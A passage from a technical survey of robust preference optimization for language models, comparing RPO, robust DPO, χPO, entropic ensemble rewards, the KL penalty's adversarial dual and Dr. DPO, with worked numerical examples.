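Taking the lowest reward for each response separately is a different problem. In the summary example, it produces the rewards (0, 0, 1) and a policy that answers C 58 percent of the time, even though neither group likes C best. The ordering also depends on the arbitrary constant in each group's rewards. Adding 2 to group 1's rewards changes the lowest values to (0, 2, 1), which puts B at the top instead of C. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a rule that combines the groups' rewards one response at a time can avoid this dependence only if it is a weighted sum plus a constant. The result does not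 rule out worst-case return with a baseline, which compares expected rewards over whole policies.

### What pooled comparisons cannot reveal

All of these methods need the groups' separate rewards, which pooled labels do not determine. In the summary example's pooled data, annotators split evenly between A and B and prefer each to C 61.1 percent of the time. A single group with rewards (0.450, 0.450, 0) would produce the same shares, but the best policy for that group is (0.379, 0.379, 0.242), not (0.422, 0.422, 0.155). More annotators would not resolve the ambiguity if each supplied only one anonymous label.

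Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, quantify how much this can cost. They study average utility, which they define as the benefit that users receive from responses, without a KL penalty in the score. Suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with reward differences κ times as large as their utility differences. With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee more than a fraction

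(2/κ) × (e^κ − 1)/(e^κ + 1)

of the utility of the best fixed distribution over responses. The limit applies however many users take part, if the available information about them says nothing about their preferences. Rewards between 0 and 4, as in the summary example, correspond to κ = 4 and a guarantee of 48 percent. This is a worst case over all populations and sets of responses, so a particular dataset may permit much better results.

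If information about users predicts their preferences, a policy can give different groups different answers. Brodkey and colleagues learn such a policy from one comparison per user and prove a bound on each group's utility, even when groups overlap. They contrast their approach with methods such as GR-DPO, which minimize only the worst group's training loss.

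## Can worst-case return be trained with a DPO-style loss?

A loss on preference pairs can sometimes find the policy with the best worst-case return, but only if it differs from the DPO loss. Depending on how the adversary can change the reward, the loss needs a term for imitating a baseline policy, a margin for each response, the scores of a separate reward model, or a different function of the policy's probabilities.

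### Adding an imitation term

With its penalty for rewards that fit the labels badly, Liu and colleagues' problem is

max over π of min over r in R of η × (E_π[r(x,y)] − E_base[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)) + L(r).

The positive number η weights return against fit. Three steps turn this problem into a loss on policies:

1. Exchange the two players, so that the adversary picks the reward first and the policy responds to it.
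2. Solve the policy's part. For a fixed reward it is ordinary RL, whose value is β log Z_r. What remains is the minimum over r of η E_base[−r(x,y) + β log Z_r(x)] + L(r).
3. Replace r by β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z_r. The two copies of β log Z_r in the first term cancel, leaving −β log π_r + β log π_ref. The second part is the same for every policy, so it can go. Inside L, Z cancels as it does in DPO.

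The result is Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO):

L_RPO(π) = L_DPO(π) + ηβ E_base[−log π(y|x)].

The second term is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, which trains the model to imitate given responses, in this case those from the baseline policy. Computing the loss doesn't require summing over all responses or sampling from the model being trained. If the preferred responses serve as the baseline, the DPO loss already needs their log-probabilities, so the imitation term adds no computation. Other researchers had already combined preference losses with SFT, and the derivation gives a reason for doing so.

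For tests on mathematics and coding, Liu and colleagues also divide each imitation loss by the number of tokens in the response. With one preferred response per prompt, this is the same as using a smaller η for prompts with longer responses. The derivation allows η to vary by prompt, so the length-normalized loss still corresponds to a worst-case objective.

### What the adversary does to the labels

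The example with two responses shows how the imitation term represents an adversary. Let q be the share of labels for A, p the policy's probability of A, and b the baseline's. Against this policy, the adversary picks the reward gap g that minimizes η(p − b)g plus the preference loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

σ(g) = q − η(p − b).

The least-favorable reward is therefore the one that would fit the labels if they favored A less often than they do. The reduction grows with the gap between how often the policy answers A and how often the baseline does. With q = 0.7, η = 0.5, an even baseline and a policy that answers A 90 percent of the time, the least-favorable reward is the one that fits a 50-50 split.

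With β = 1 and an even reference policy, the closed-form optimum has p = σ(g), so

p = (q + ηb)/(1 + η).

This is a weighted average of the label share and the baseline share. For q = 0.7, b = 0.5 and η = 0.5, the policy answers A 63 percent of the time. If the preferred responses serve as the baseline, then b is also 0.7 and the imitation term changes nothing.

It changes much more when the comparisons leave some responses out. Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy π_ref answers A and B 45 percent of the time each and C 10 percent of the time. The dataset has a single comparison, in which A beat B. Every policy that never answers B and sometimes answers A minimizes the DPO loss, including one that answers C half the time. Restricting the policy to responses π_ref can produce does not help, because C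 is one of them.

The table compares policies for this dataset. The last two rows use π_ref as the baseline, with β = 1:

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.68 |
| DPO, one of many optima | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 |
| RPO, preferred response as baseline | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| RPO, π_ref as baseline, η = 0.005 | 89.8% | 0.2% | 10% | 0.90 |
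| RPO, π_ref as baseline, η = 1 | 68.7% | 21.3% | 10% | 0.79 |

Even a very small η, such as the 0.005 Liu and colleagues chose for their main experiments, matters here because it selects one policy from the many that minimize the DPO loss. Changing β cannot select among them, since β only sets how strongly each comparison raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

The perfect score in the third row depends on the one label being right. If the annotator had picked B by mistake, RPO with that baseline would always answer B, for any η. With π_ref as the baseline and η = 1, the policy would still answer A 21.3 percent of the time. Imitating the preferred responses protects against responses that nobody has judged, while imitating π_ref also limits the effect of wrong labels.

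### Do neural reward models meet the conditions?

Only the first of the three steps, swapping the order of the two players, can fail. Liu and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.6 that the swap is valid if the reward class R is compact and the objective satisfies the slightly weakened form of convexity described earlier. Linear reward models with bounded weights meet both conditions. Liu and colleagues also name Lipschitz continuous rewards, whose values cannot change faster than a fixed rate.

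Compactness of R matters less than convexity. If there are finitely many responses and the policy is unrestricted, the set of policies is already compact, and Sion's theorem requires only one of the two sets to be compact. Compactness of R, however, guarantees that a least-favorable reward exists. In the three-response example with the preferred response as baseline, no finite reward is least favorable, because a larger gap always lowers the loss, and the policy that always answers A is reached only in the limit. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and β = 1, a least-favorable reward exists, and its policy answers A 69 percent of the time, B 25 percent and C 6 percent.

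A neural reward model can meet the compactness condition if its weights stay within fixed bounds. Convexity is harder to satisfy because averaging the outputs of two networks usually takes a network about twice as wide, so networks of one fixed size do not form a convex class.

RPO has the same difficulty with its policies, because its reward class consists of the implicit rewards of one language model. The average of two implicit rewards corresponds to the normalized geometric mean of the two policies, which a single model of the same size can rarely represent exactly. The theorem requires a weaker condition than an exact average, but there is no general reason to expect a fixed architecture to satisfy it. Theorem 5.6 therefore does not cover the models of about seven billion parameters that Liu and colleagues trained, though it may be a good approximation for networks this flexible.

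When the condition fails, the value of the exchanged problem is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, as in the earlier two-reward example. A low RPO loss then does not guarantee a high worst-case return.

### Giving each response its own interval

The maximum and minimum don't need to be exchanged if one reward is the worst for every policy. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026) study such a case in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*. They start from an estimated reward r̂ and let the true reward of each response vary independently between r̂ − κ and r̂ + κ, where κ(x,y) can differ between responses.

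Their objective has no baseline. A policy's probabilities are never negative, so lowering any reward never raises the return, and the adversary always picks r̂ − κ. The problem becomes ordinary RL with this reward:

π_rob(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp((r̂(x,y) − κ(x,y))/β).

If the DPO policy is the closed-form optimum for r̂, then the robust policy is the DPO policy multiplied by exp(−κ/β) and rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one. Suppose 70 percent of labels favor A over B, β = 1, the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, and κ is 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B. The reward gap falls from 0.847 to 0.447, and A's share of answers falls from 70 to 61 percent. Uncertainty changes the policy only when κ differs between responses to the same prompt. If κ were 0.5 for both responses, the factor would cancel and A's share would stay at 70 percent.

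An uncertainty penalty that depends only on the prompt therefore has no effect on the optimal policy. In *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) interpret part of their method as subtracting such a penalty from the reward, so any benefit must come from another part of the loss.

The simple formula also relies on leaving out the baseline. With a baseline, the adversary gains by lowering the rewards of responses that the policy gives more often than the baseline does and raising the rest, so the worst-case reward depends on the policy again. If the baseline is π_ref, then at the saddle point the adversary moves every reward as close to a common level, β log Z, as its interval permits. A response whose interval contains that level keeps its reference probability.

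Suppose that A, B and C are equally likely under π_ref, β = 1, and the estimated rewards are 1, 0 and 1.5. Annotators have compared A and B many times, so κ is 0.2 for both, but C's estimate is poor and its κ is 1.5. The policies are as follows:

| Objective | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL on r̂ | 33% | 12% | 55% |
| Worst case, no baseline | 55% | 20% | 25% |
| Worst case, π_ref as baseline | 43% | 24% | 33% |

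Both robust policies choose C much less often than ordinary RL does. Without a baseline, the policy chooses C less often than π_ref does, although C has the highest estimated reward. With π_ref as the baseline, the probability of C returns to exactly one third. Which policy is preferable depends on whether the developer considers an unfamiliar response a risk in itself or trusts the starting model about it.

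### Treating the reward as a distribution

An interval treats its two ends as just as plausible as its center. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, instead give each response a probability distribution p over its possible rewards. The adversary may replace p by any distribution Q, at a price of τ times KL(Q‖p). For one response, it minimizes

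E_Q[r] + τ KL(Q‖p).

The adversary in KLDPO's algorithm solves the same problem with losses in place of rewards. Here its best Q is proportional to p(r) exp(−r/τ), which gives the entropic effective reward,

−τ log E_p[exp(−r/τ)].

Hahami and colleagues set τ equal to β for simplicity, which makes the effective reward −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]. They note that the two coefficients need not be equal, since τ controls the adversary and β controls the distance from π_ref. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the effective reward with τ = β is exactly μ − σ²/(2β). Ordinary RL on the effective reward gives the robust policy.

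The formula links several ways of combining scores from an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same task. As τ grows, the effective reward approaches the ensemble's mean score, and as τ shrinks, it approaches the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula exactly equals another common rule, the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose that eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −2, while all ten give a second response a score of 1. The first response has a mean score of 1.2, so with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives the two responses equally often, a policy trained on the mean gives the first response 55 percent of the time. At τ = 1, the first response's effective reward is −0.46, and its share falls to 19 percent. Using the minimum, −2, would reduce its share to 5 percent.

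The variance rule can be inaccurate for such a lopsided distribution. The ten scores have a variance of 2.56. At τ = 0.25, the exact effective reward is −1.60, but the variance rule, which assumes a normal distribution, gives −3.92, far below any model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the rule for small ensembles, because a few scores provide little information about the rest of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71 percent with five models.

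The sign of the correction comes from assuming an adversary, since uncertainty about the reward does not by itself imply caution. In the same paper, a Bayesian derivation averages exp(r/β) over the uncertain reward. This gives β log E_p[exp(r/β)], or μ + σ²/(2β) for a normal distribution, which raises the effective reward of uncertain responses.

Because the adversary acts on each response separately, the effective reward has the same drawback as taking the lowest reward for each response. In the earlier summary example, treating the two groups as equally likely reward models gives effective rewards of 0.675, 0.675 and 1 at τ = 1. The resulting policy produces the medium summary 41 percent of the time, compared with 15.5 percent for the policy with the best worst-case return over whole reward functions.

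### Where the uncertainty has to come from

Neither κ nor σ can be recovered from the DPO policy. Suppose A beats B in 7 of 10 comparisons for one prompt and 7,000 of 10,000 for another. The best-fitting reward gap is 0.847 in both cases, so DPO's optimal policy adjusts the odds of A over B by the same factor for both prompts. But the standard error of the gap is about 0.69 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. Hahami and colleagues point out that a reward model that outputs one score has the same limitation. They suggest an ensemble or a Bayesian final layer, which outputs a mean and a variance.

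Ahmed and colleagues compute κ from a network they build for each prompt. The network links every compared pair of responses and weights each link by the number of comparisons. A response has a large κ if few comparisons connect it to the rest. They prove that if the rewards are bounded and the network connects every response, then with high probability all the true rewards lie within the resulting intervals.

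If annotators compare A with B a hundred times and B with C once, the values of κ for A, B and C are in the ratio 0.34 to 0.34 to 0.67. The penalty therefore lowers C relative to A and B but barely changes A relative to B.

Most preference datasets for language models contain a single pair of responses per prompt. The network then has two points and one link, and by symmetry both responses have the same κ. The factor cancels, so the method does not change their relative probabilities. All other responses are outside the network, and the theorem gives no interval for them. To use the method on text, a developer would need a way to estimate uncertainty for responses that resemble the compared ones.

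Once κ is available, a small change to DPO is enough to train the robust policy. Its implicit reward is r̂ − κ, up to a constant for each prompt. Adding κ back recovers r̂, which is what the preference loss should fit. The loss for one comparison is therefore

−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) + κ(x,y_w) − κ(x,y_l)).

In the example with κ at 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, the margin is 0.4. The loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap plus 0.4 equals 0.847, which gives the robust gap of 0.447. R-DPO, which Wang and colleagues list among their comparison methods, already has this form. Its margin is a constant times the difference in length between the two responses, so it is the robust loss for an adversary who can lower a reward in proportion to the length of the response.

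The margin affects only responses that appear in comparisons. For the others, the developer could apply the factor exp(−κ/β) when the model generates text. The factor is never greater than one, so the developer can sample a response from the DPO policy, keep it with probability exp(−κ/β), and otherwise try again. The kept responses are distributed exactly according to the robust policy. This requires many samples when β is small, however. At β = 0.1, a response with κ = 0.5 is kept less than 1% of the time.

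### Distilling a family of reward models

Fisch and colleagues train a reward model first and then transfer its scores to the policy without RL. Their distillation loss is the average squared difference between the reward gap and the implicit reward gap:

L_distill(r,π) = E[(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2) − β log(π(y1|x)/π_ref(y1|x)) + β log(π(y2|x)/π_ref(y2|x)))²].

The pairs need no labels, because the reward model supplies the target. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover all prompts and responses, the policy that minimizes this loss is the closed-form optimum for r. This holds regardless of how the developer obtained r, so distillation can train the policy with the best worst-case return if the least-favorable reward is already known.

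Usually the least-favorable reward is unknown, and the developer has only a family of plausible reward models. For this case Fisch and colleagues rely on their Theorem 2, the projection that picks whichever model's optimal policy has the smallest KL(π_ref‖π). They relax the requirement of an exact match into a penalty, which gives the loss

min over k of L_distill(r_k,π) + γ KL(π_ref‖π).

The second term makes the objective cautious by favoring the reward model whose optimal policy stays closest to π_ref. The minimum may still look optimistic, since the policy has to match only the reward model it fits best.

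The loss has the same problem with finite lists as the projection. In their experiments, Fisch and colleagues increase γ from 0.0001 to 0.01 during training. In the earlier example with reward gaps of −1.386 and 2.197, the loss at both values of γ is lowest for a policy that answers A about 20 percent of the time, although answering A half the time is best for the worst case.

Letting the policy match any weighted average of the reward models would fix this. Every gap between −1.386 and 2.197, including zero, would then be an allowed target, and π_ref would minimize both terms at once. This adds a set of weights to the optimization but no new reward models.

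Fisch and colleagues train five reward models on subsets in which the longer summary wins between 20 and 80 percent of the comparisons, so the family covers different degrees of bias toward length. They also select the closest reward model separately for each small batch of training examples. The policy can therefore follow different reward models on different prompts, which effectively makes the ambiguity set larger than the five original functions.

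The loss is sound with a single reward model. Fisch and colleagues show that its optimum also solves the projection problem for a larger set of rewards, namely all those whose gaps differ from the model's by at most a certain mean squared amount. This set is convex, so the projection gives the best worst-case return for an unrestricted policy. The developer's choice of γ determines the size of the set.

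The same reasoning works without a reward model. Fisch and colleagues' pessimistic DPO minimizes

L_DPO(π) + γ KL(π_ref‖π).

The only part of this KL divergence that depends on π is the average of −log π over responses from π_ref. Pessimistic DPO is therefore RPO with π_ref as the baseline and γ = ηβ, although Liu and colleagues start from a penalty on badly fitting rewards and Fisch and colleagues start from a set of rewards. Here the set contains every reward whose preference loss is within some distance of the minimum. This set is convex because the logistic loss is convex in the reward, so the problem with finite lists does not arise.

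### Changing the regularizer

All the methods so far keep the KL penalty and change what surrounds it. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the penalty itself is too weak to prevent a policy from exploiting errors in the reward. Their method, χPO, adds a chi-squared penalty. Write z for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The policy then maximizes

E_π[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) − (β/2) E_ref[(z − 1)²],

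where E_ref is the average over responses from π_ref. Setting the derivative to zero gives a new relation between reward and policy,

r(x,y) = β(z + log z) + a constant for each prompt.

The constant again cancels within a comparison. χPO's loss is DPO's with log z replaced by z + log z, which Huang and colleagues describe as a one-line change. Unlike a chi-squared penalty alone, the combined penalty keeps every probability positive, so each policy still corresponds to one reward.

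The difference is largest for responses that π_ref rarely gives. Suppose π_ref answers C 1 percent of the time and A otherwise, and an error makes C's reward 5 points higher than A's. With β = 1, KL-regularized RL raises C's share to 60 percent, while the χPO objective raises it to 4.4 percent. With the KL penalty alone, the ratio z grows exponentially with the reward. The term χPO adds makes that growth roughly linear once z is large.

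The chi-squared term is also equivalent to an explicit adversary. Let the adversary add an error e(x,y) to the reward at a price of E_ref[e²]/(2β), and use π_ref as the baseline for that error. The adversary minimizes

E_ref[(z − 1)e] + E_ref[e²]/(2β).

The minimum is at e = −β(z − 1), and its value is −(β/2) E_ref[(z − 1)²], which is the added penalty. χPO therefore optimizes a worst-case return against an adversary that is penalized for the squared error on responses drawn from π_ref. Errors on responses that are rare under π_ref add little to the adversary's penalty, so the policy has to limit how much probability it adds to those responses.

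χPO leaves reward fitting unchanged. The equivalent two-stage method fits an ordinary reward model and then runs RL with both KL and χ² penalties, so its optimal policy need not match that of KL-regularized RLHF. In return, Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee that requires the data to cover only the policy one wants to compete with, not every policy training might reach.

*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) changes the regularizer and adds an adversary over rewards as well. Its method, POWER, replaces the KL penalty by a weighted entropy, −Σ w(y) π(y|x) log π(y|x), where the developer chooses a positive weight w(y) for each response. The optimal policy for a reward then satisfies

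r(x,y) = β(w(y) log π(y|x) + w(y)) + a constant for each prompt,

and substituting this into the preference loss gives a weighted difference of log-probabilities. The reference policy no longer appears. The objective subtracts a baseline, as RPO does, and the same three steps turn the adversary into an imitation term, in which w(y) weights each baseline response. They also leave a term that RPO does not have, the average of w(y) over the policy's own responses. If w is the same for every response, this average is a constant. Otherwise, estimating it takes samples from the model under training, which is one of the costs that DPO was designed to avoid.

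## Is the KL penalty already an adversary?

The KL penalty changes a policy's score in the same way as an adversary that alters the reward and is penalized for doing so. Plain DPO has the same optimal policies as RLHF, so it has whatever robustness the penalty gives RLHF. That robustness depends on β and π_ref, not on the amount of preference data, and it can fail when the reward errors are large. It also differs from the robustness that Wu, Xie and colleagues attribute to DPO in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, where the policy serves as the worst-case distribution.

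### From penalty to adversary

Let an adversary subtract an amount g(y) from the reward of each response to a prompt. For every policy,

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = min over g of E_π[r − g] + β log E_ref[exp(g/β)].

The last term is the price the adversary pays. To prove the equality, treat g as a reward function and let π_g be its closed-form optimum. The inversion from the DPO derivation gives

g = β log(π_g/π_ref) + β log E_ref[exp(g/β)].

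Substituting this for g in E_π[r − g] cancels the price, and the right-hand side becomes

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) + β KL(π‖π_g).

Only the last term depends on g. It is never negative, and it is zero when π_g = π. The adversary's best g is therefore the reward for which π is optimal, which is the implicit reward of π plus any constant. The constant has no effect because it raises the adversary's penalty by as much as it lowers the reward.

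For the closed-form optimum π_r, the implicit reward is r − β log Z, so subtracting it from r leaves β log Z for every response. Suppose again that 70 percent of labels favor A, β = 1 and π_ref is even, so the rewards are 0.847 and 0. The adversary lowers A's reward by 0.336 and raises B's by 0.511, which makes both 0.511. All policies then earn the same expected reward, so the developer gains nothing by switching to another. If the policy always answers A, the adversary instead lowers A's reward by 0.693, which leaves a return of 0.154.

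### Where the result comes from

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a general version of this result for reinforcement learning. They also showed that the best policy under a regularizer is optimal for the reward the adversary chooses when there is no regularizer. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out which reward changes a KL adversary can make. They credit Ortega and Lee (2014) with the single-step KL case and with the observation that the altered rewards are equal at the optimum.

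In DPO's notation, the adversary can make any change with

E_ref[exp(g/β)] ≤ 1,

and the worst change in this set gives the same score as the KL penalty. (Brekelmans and colleagues write β for the inverse of DPO's β.) The adversary cannot lower every reward at once, and by Jensen's inequality it cannot lower the average reward under π_ref at all. The set grows with β, so a stronger penalty protects against more changes.

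*Twice regularized MDPs* works in the opposite direction, deriving a regularizer from a set of possible rewards. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, its set for the KL penalty is smaller than theirs and has a different shape, but both sets have the same worst case. The KL penalty therefore corresponds to more than one set of possible rewards.

Work in 2025 and 2026 extended these results. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) applied them to text generation. Best-of-N sampling generates N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. The paper's variant instead picks one of the N at random, with probabilities set by a KL-regularized optimum, which gives it the guarantee above. However, the last step of the derivation keeps both the KL penalty and the adversary that replaces it. This counts the penalty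 twice, which has the same effect as doubling β. In the example, A's share would fall from 70 to 60 percent.

*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren et al., 2025) studies a regularizer that encourages an agent to visit many different states. It proves that this regularization is equivalent to robustness to reward changes. It also proves that no regularizer that depends only on the policy and the original environment can reproduce worst-case performance when the environment's responses to actions change. For a chatbot, such a change might be a shift in how users reply.

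In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) remove rewards that rank all policies alike from the adversary's set. They prove that the equality with the KL penalty still holds, and report higher returns on control tasks and games. Their proof assumes that the removed differences leave every policy's return unchanged. Without that assumption, the choice of constant matters, as it does for explicit reward adversaries. In their one-step example, each of two actions can have any reward between 0 and 1. Fixing the second action's reward at zero makes the best worst-case policy always take that action, while centering the two rewards around zero makes it take each action half the time.

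### Which reward errors does the penalty cover?

Let e(y) be the fitted reward minus the true reward. This error is one of the changes the adversary could have made, so the dual form bounds the true return of every policy:

E_π[r − e] ≥ E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) − β log E_ref[exp(e/β)].

Preference data do not determine the constant in either reward, so it is more informative to bound the improvement over π_ref. For any function f of the response, define

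D(f) = β log E_ref[exp(f/β)] − E_ref[f].

This quantity is zero if f is the same for every response, and close to the variance of f under π_ref divided by 2β if f varies little compared with β. By the bound, the true expected reward of π_r exceeds that of π_ref by at least D(r) − D(e). The optimal policy for the fitted reward is therefore sure to improve on π_ref if the fitted reward varies more than its error does, as measured by D.

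In the example, D(r) is 0.087. If only 60 percent of people really prefer A, the error has D(e) = 0.024, so the bound guarantees an improvement of at least 0.063, and the actual improvement is 0.081. If only 40 percent prefer A, the fitted reward ranks the responses incorrectly, D(e) rises to 0.185, and the policy is worse than π_ref by 0.081.

A large error on a rare response can do much more damage. In the χPO example, an error that scores C 5 points above A raises C's share of answers from 1 to 60 percent under the KL penalty. If C is really 5 points below A, the policy's true expected reward is 3 points below A's, while π_ref's is 0.05 points below.

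The bound gives no protection if E_ref[exp(e/β)] is infinite. This happens for every β if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high fitted reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, while its true reward stays near that of π_ref. For example, if the probability of an error above t is 1/t² under π_ref, one response in a million has an error above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 1 percent of the time gains at least 10 points of fitted reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.08.

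Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound. The two reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-scoring one for 1 percent of responses would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. But they doubt that errors are independent of true quality in practice.

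Changing the regularizer can help with heavy-tailed rewards. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses a Rényi divergence, under which a response's probability grows as a power of its reward instead of exponentially. For a broad class of tails, this keeps the fitted reward from growing without bound at any fixed divergence. The standard DPO loss assumes the exponential relation, so it would no longer match the RL problem.

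The KL penalty also cannot correct an error that gives a good and a bad response the same reward, because the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities under π_ref. In an experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), the checker accepted some wrong answers. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 reduced accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent, because it held the model to the starting model's mix of accepted answers, which training would otherwise have improved.

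### Is DPO distributionally robust optimization?

Wu and colleagues argue that it is, starting from the problem

max over π of E_π[r], subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ η.

In the adversarial reading of the KL penalty, π_ref is the nominal distribution, η is the radius of the ambiguity set, and the optimal π is the worst-case distribution. DPO's reward formula does follow from maximizing expected reward over this set, with β as the multiplier for the constraint. But the maximizer is the best-case distribution in the set. The worst-case distribution minimizes expected reward and is proportional to π_ref exp(−r/β).

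In the example, the policy that answers A 70 percent of the time has a KL divergence of 0.082 from π_ref. It has the highest expected reward, 0.593, of any distribution in the ball of that radius around π_ref. The distribution in the ball with the lowest expected reward, 0.254, answers A 30 percent of the time.

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues describe the maximization as "aiming for maximal reward" and note that the inner criterion of distributionally robust optimization varies between applications. Their argument makes sense as an account of search, because a good policy may be far from π_ref if developers trained π_ref on poor examples. A larger ball, or equivalently a smaller β, lets training reach that policy. Their experiments support this. With a reference model trained entirely on low-quality film reviews, β = 0.01 gave better results than β = 0.1. On a dialogue dataset, the best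 β fell as they replaced more of the reference model's training examples with responses that annotators had rejected.

However, this is a reason to distrust π_ref, whereas the adversary in the dual form represents distrust of the reward. The two concerns call for opposite changes to β. A smaller β lets the policy move further from a poor reference model, but it also gives errors in the fitted reward more influence.

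Wu and colleagues also give a formula for β, √(V/(2η)), where V is the reward's variance under π_ref. This is an approximation for small balls. In the example, it gives 1.04 when the true value is 1, but 0.36 when the true value is 0.1.

### The sign of the Dr. DPO loss

The same paper proposes a second method, Dr. DPO, to deal with preference pairs whose labels are the wrong way round. Its loss is

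L_Dr = −β′ log E_P[exp(h/β′)],

where P is the distribution of the data, h is the log-likelihood of a label under the policy's implicit reward, and β′ is a new coefficient. Since h is the negative of the DPO loss ℓ on that comparison, the argument used for the KL penalty gives

L_Dr = min over Q of E_Q[ℓ] + β′ KL(Q‖P).

In Dr. DPO, the minimizing Q multiplies the probability of each comparison by a factor proportional to exp(−ℓ/β′), so comparisons with a high loss ℓ get less weight. KLDPO maximizes over Q instead, so those comparisons get more weight. Dr. DPO therefore optimizes for a favorable reweighting of the data, although Wu and colleagues describe it as optimizing against the worst case.

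This confusion is easy to make because Hahami and colleagues use the same expression, −τ log E[exp(−r/τ)], for a worst-case reward. The expression gives more weight to low values, so it is pessimistic when applied to a reward and optimistic when applied to a loss.

A toy example from Wu and colleagues shows which pairs Dr. DPO favors. A correctly labeled pair has a log-likelihood of −0.1 and a flipped pair has −1.0. With β′ = 0.1, Dr. DPO gives the correct pair a weight of about 2 and the flipped pair a weight of about 0, for a weighted sum of −0.2. Wu and colleagues say these weights qualify as a worst-case distribution, but a worst-case adversary with the same coefficient would reverse them, and the sum would be −2.0.

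The sign also affects the paper's theoretical guarantee, which is supposed to give an upper bound on the loss under an ideal, correctly labeled distribution. The proof bounds the average of h, then drops the minus sign in the definition of L_Dr. With the sign restored, the argument gives a lower bound instead, so the loss could still be high.

### Flipped labels and real disagreement

Optimism is useful when the high-loss pairs are mostly mistakes. Suppose a model has learned from the rest of the data that one response's reward is 3 higher than another's. At β′ = 1, optimism gives a correctly labeled copy of that pair about 20 times as much weight as a flipped copy. KLDPO with τ = 1 reverses this ratio, which is harmful if the flipped label is wrong.

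Dr. DPO cannot tell a mistake from a minority opinion, however. If a share q of the labels for a pair favors A and β′ is greater than 1, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

g = β′/(β′ − 1) × log(q/(1 − q)).

Dr. DPO therefore enlarges every gap, while KLDPO shrinks it. If the data fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, this has the same effect as plain DPO with a weaker KL penalty, β(1 − 1/β′). For q = 0.7, β = 1 and an even reference policy, the results are as follows:

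| Method | Adjustment to the data | Reward gap | Answers that are A |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLDPO, τ = 2 | Worst case | 0.565 | 64% |
| Plain DPO | None | 0.847 | 70% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | Best case | 1.695 | 84% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | Best case | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

If everyone prefers A and 30 percent of the labels are flipped, the last row is right. If 30 percent of people prefer B, the last row erases their preference. The labels are the same in both cases, so choosing a method requires outside knowledge about how the B labels arose.

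For β′ below 1, the result can also depend on where training starts. With q = 0.7 and β′ = 0.5, the loss pushes the model toward A if it initially predicts that more than 30 percent of labels favor A, and toward B otherwise. DPO training starts at π_ref, which predicts 50 percent for every pair, so training on this pair alone correctly moves the model toward A. In a neural network, early updates from other pairs could first move the prediction below 30 percent.

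The change of variables still holds, because the proof for worst-case losses also works with a minimum over Q. Fitting a reward with the Dr. DPO loss and then running ordinary KL-regularized RL gives the same optimal policies as Dr. DPO if the loss has a minimizer. At β′ = 1, the default that Wu and colleagues recommend, no finite gap minimizes the loss for a pair with 70 percent of its labels for A. Reward fitting and Dr. DPO then both increase the gap indefinitely, and in the limit the policy never answers B.

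## What changes when models are limited and data are finite?

When models are limited, robust DPO and robust RLHF can have different optimal policies even if the adversary controls only the preference data. Limited models and scarce data are also among the main reasons to use an adversary. If the reward class contains the true reward and data are unlimited, the same reward fits best regardless of the mix of prompts and response pairs.

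### When a change in the mix has no effect

Suppose labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with a true reward r\*, and the reward class contains r\* (realizability). The adversary is limited to covariate shift, meaning it may change how often each prompt and response pair occurs, but not how annotators label a given pair.

Take a pair for which r\* gives response A a probability p of winning, and let s be the probability under some other reward r. The expected logistic loss of r on this pair is

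H(p) + KL(p‖s),

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of the label. Under r\* the KL term is zero for every pair, so no reward has a lower loss on any pair. As with the groups in GR-DPO, what is best on every pair is also best for the worst mix, so the true reward minimizes the worst-case preference loss, whatever mixes the set contains.

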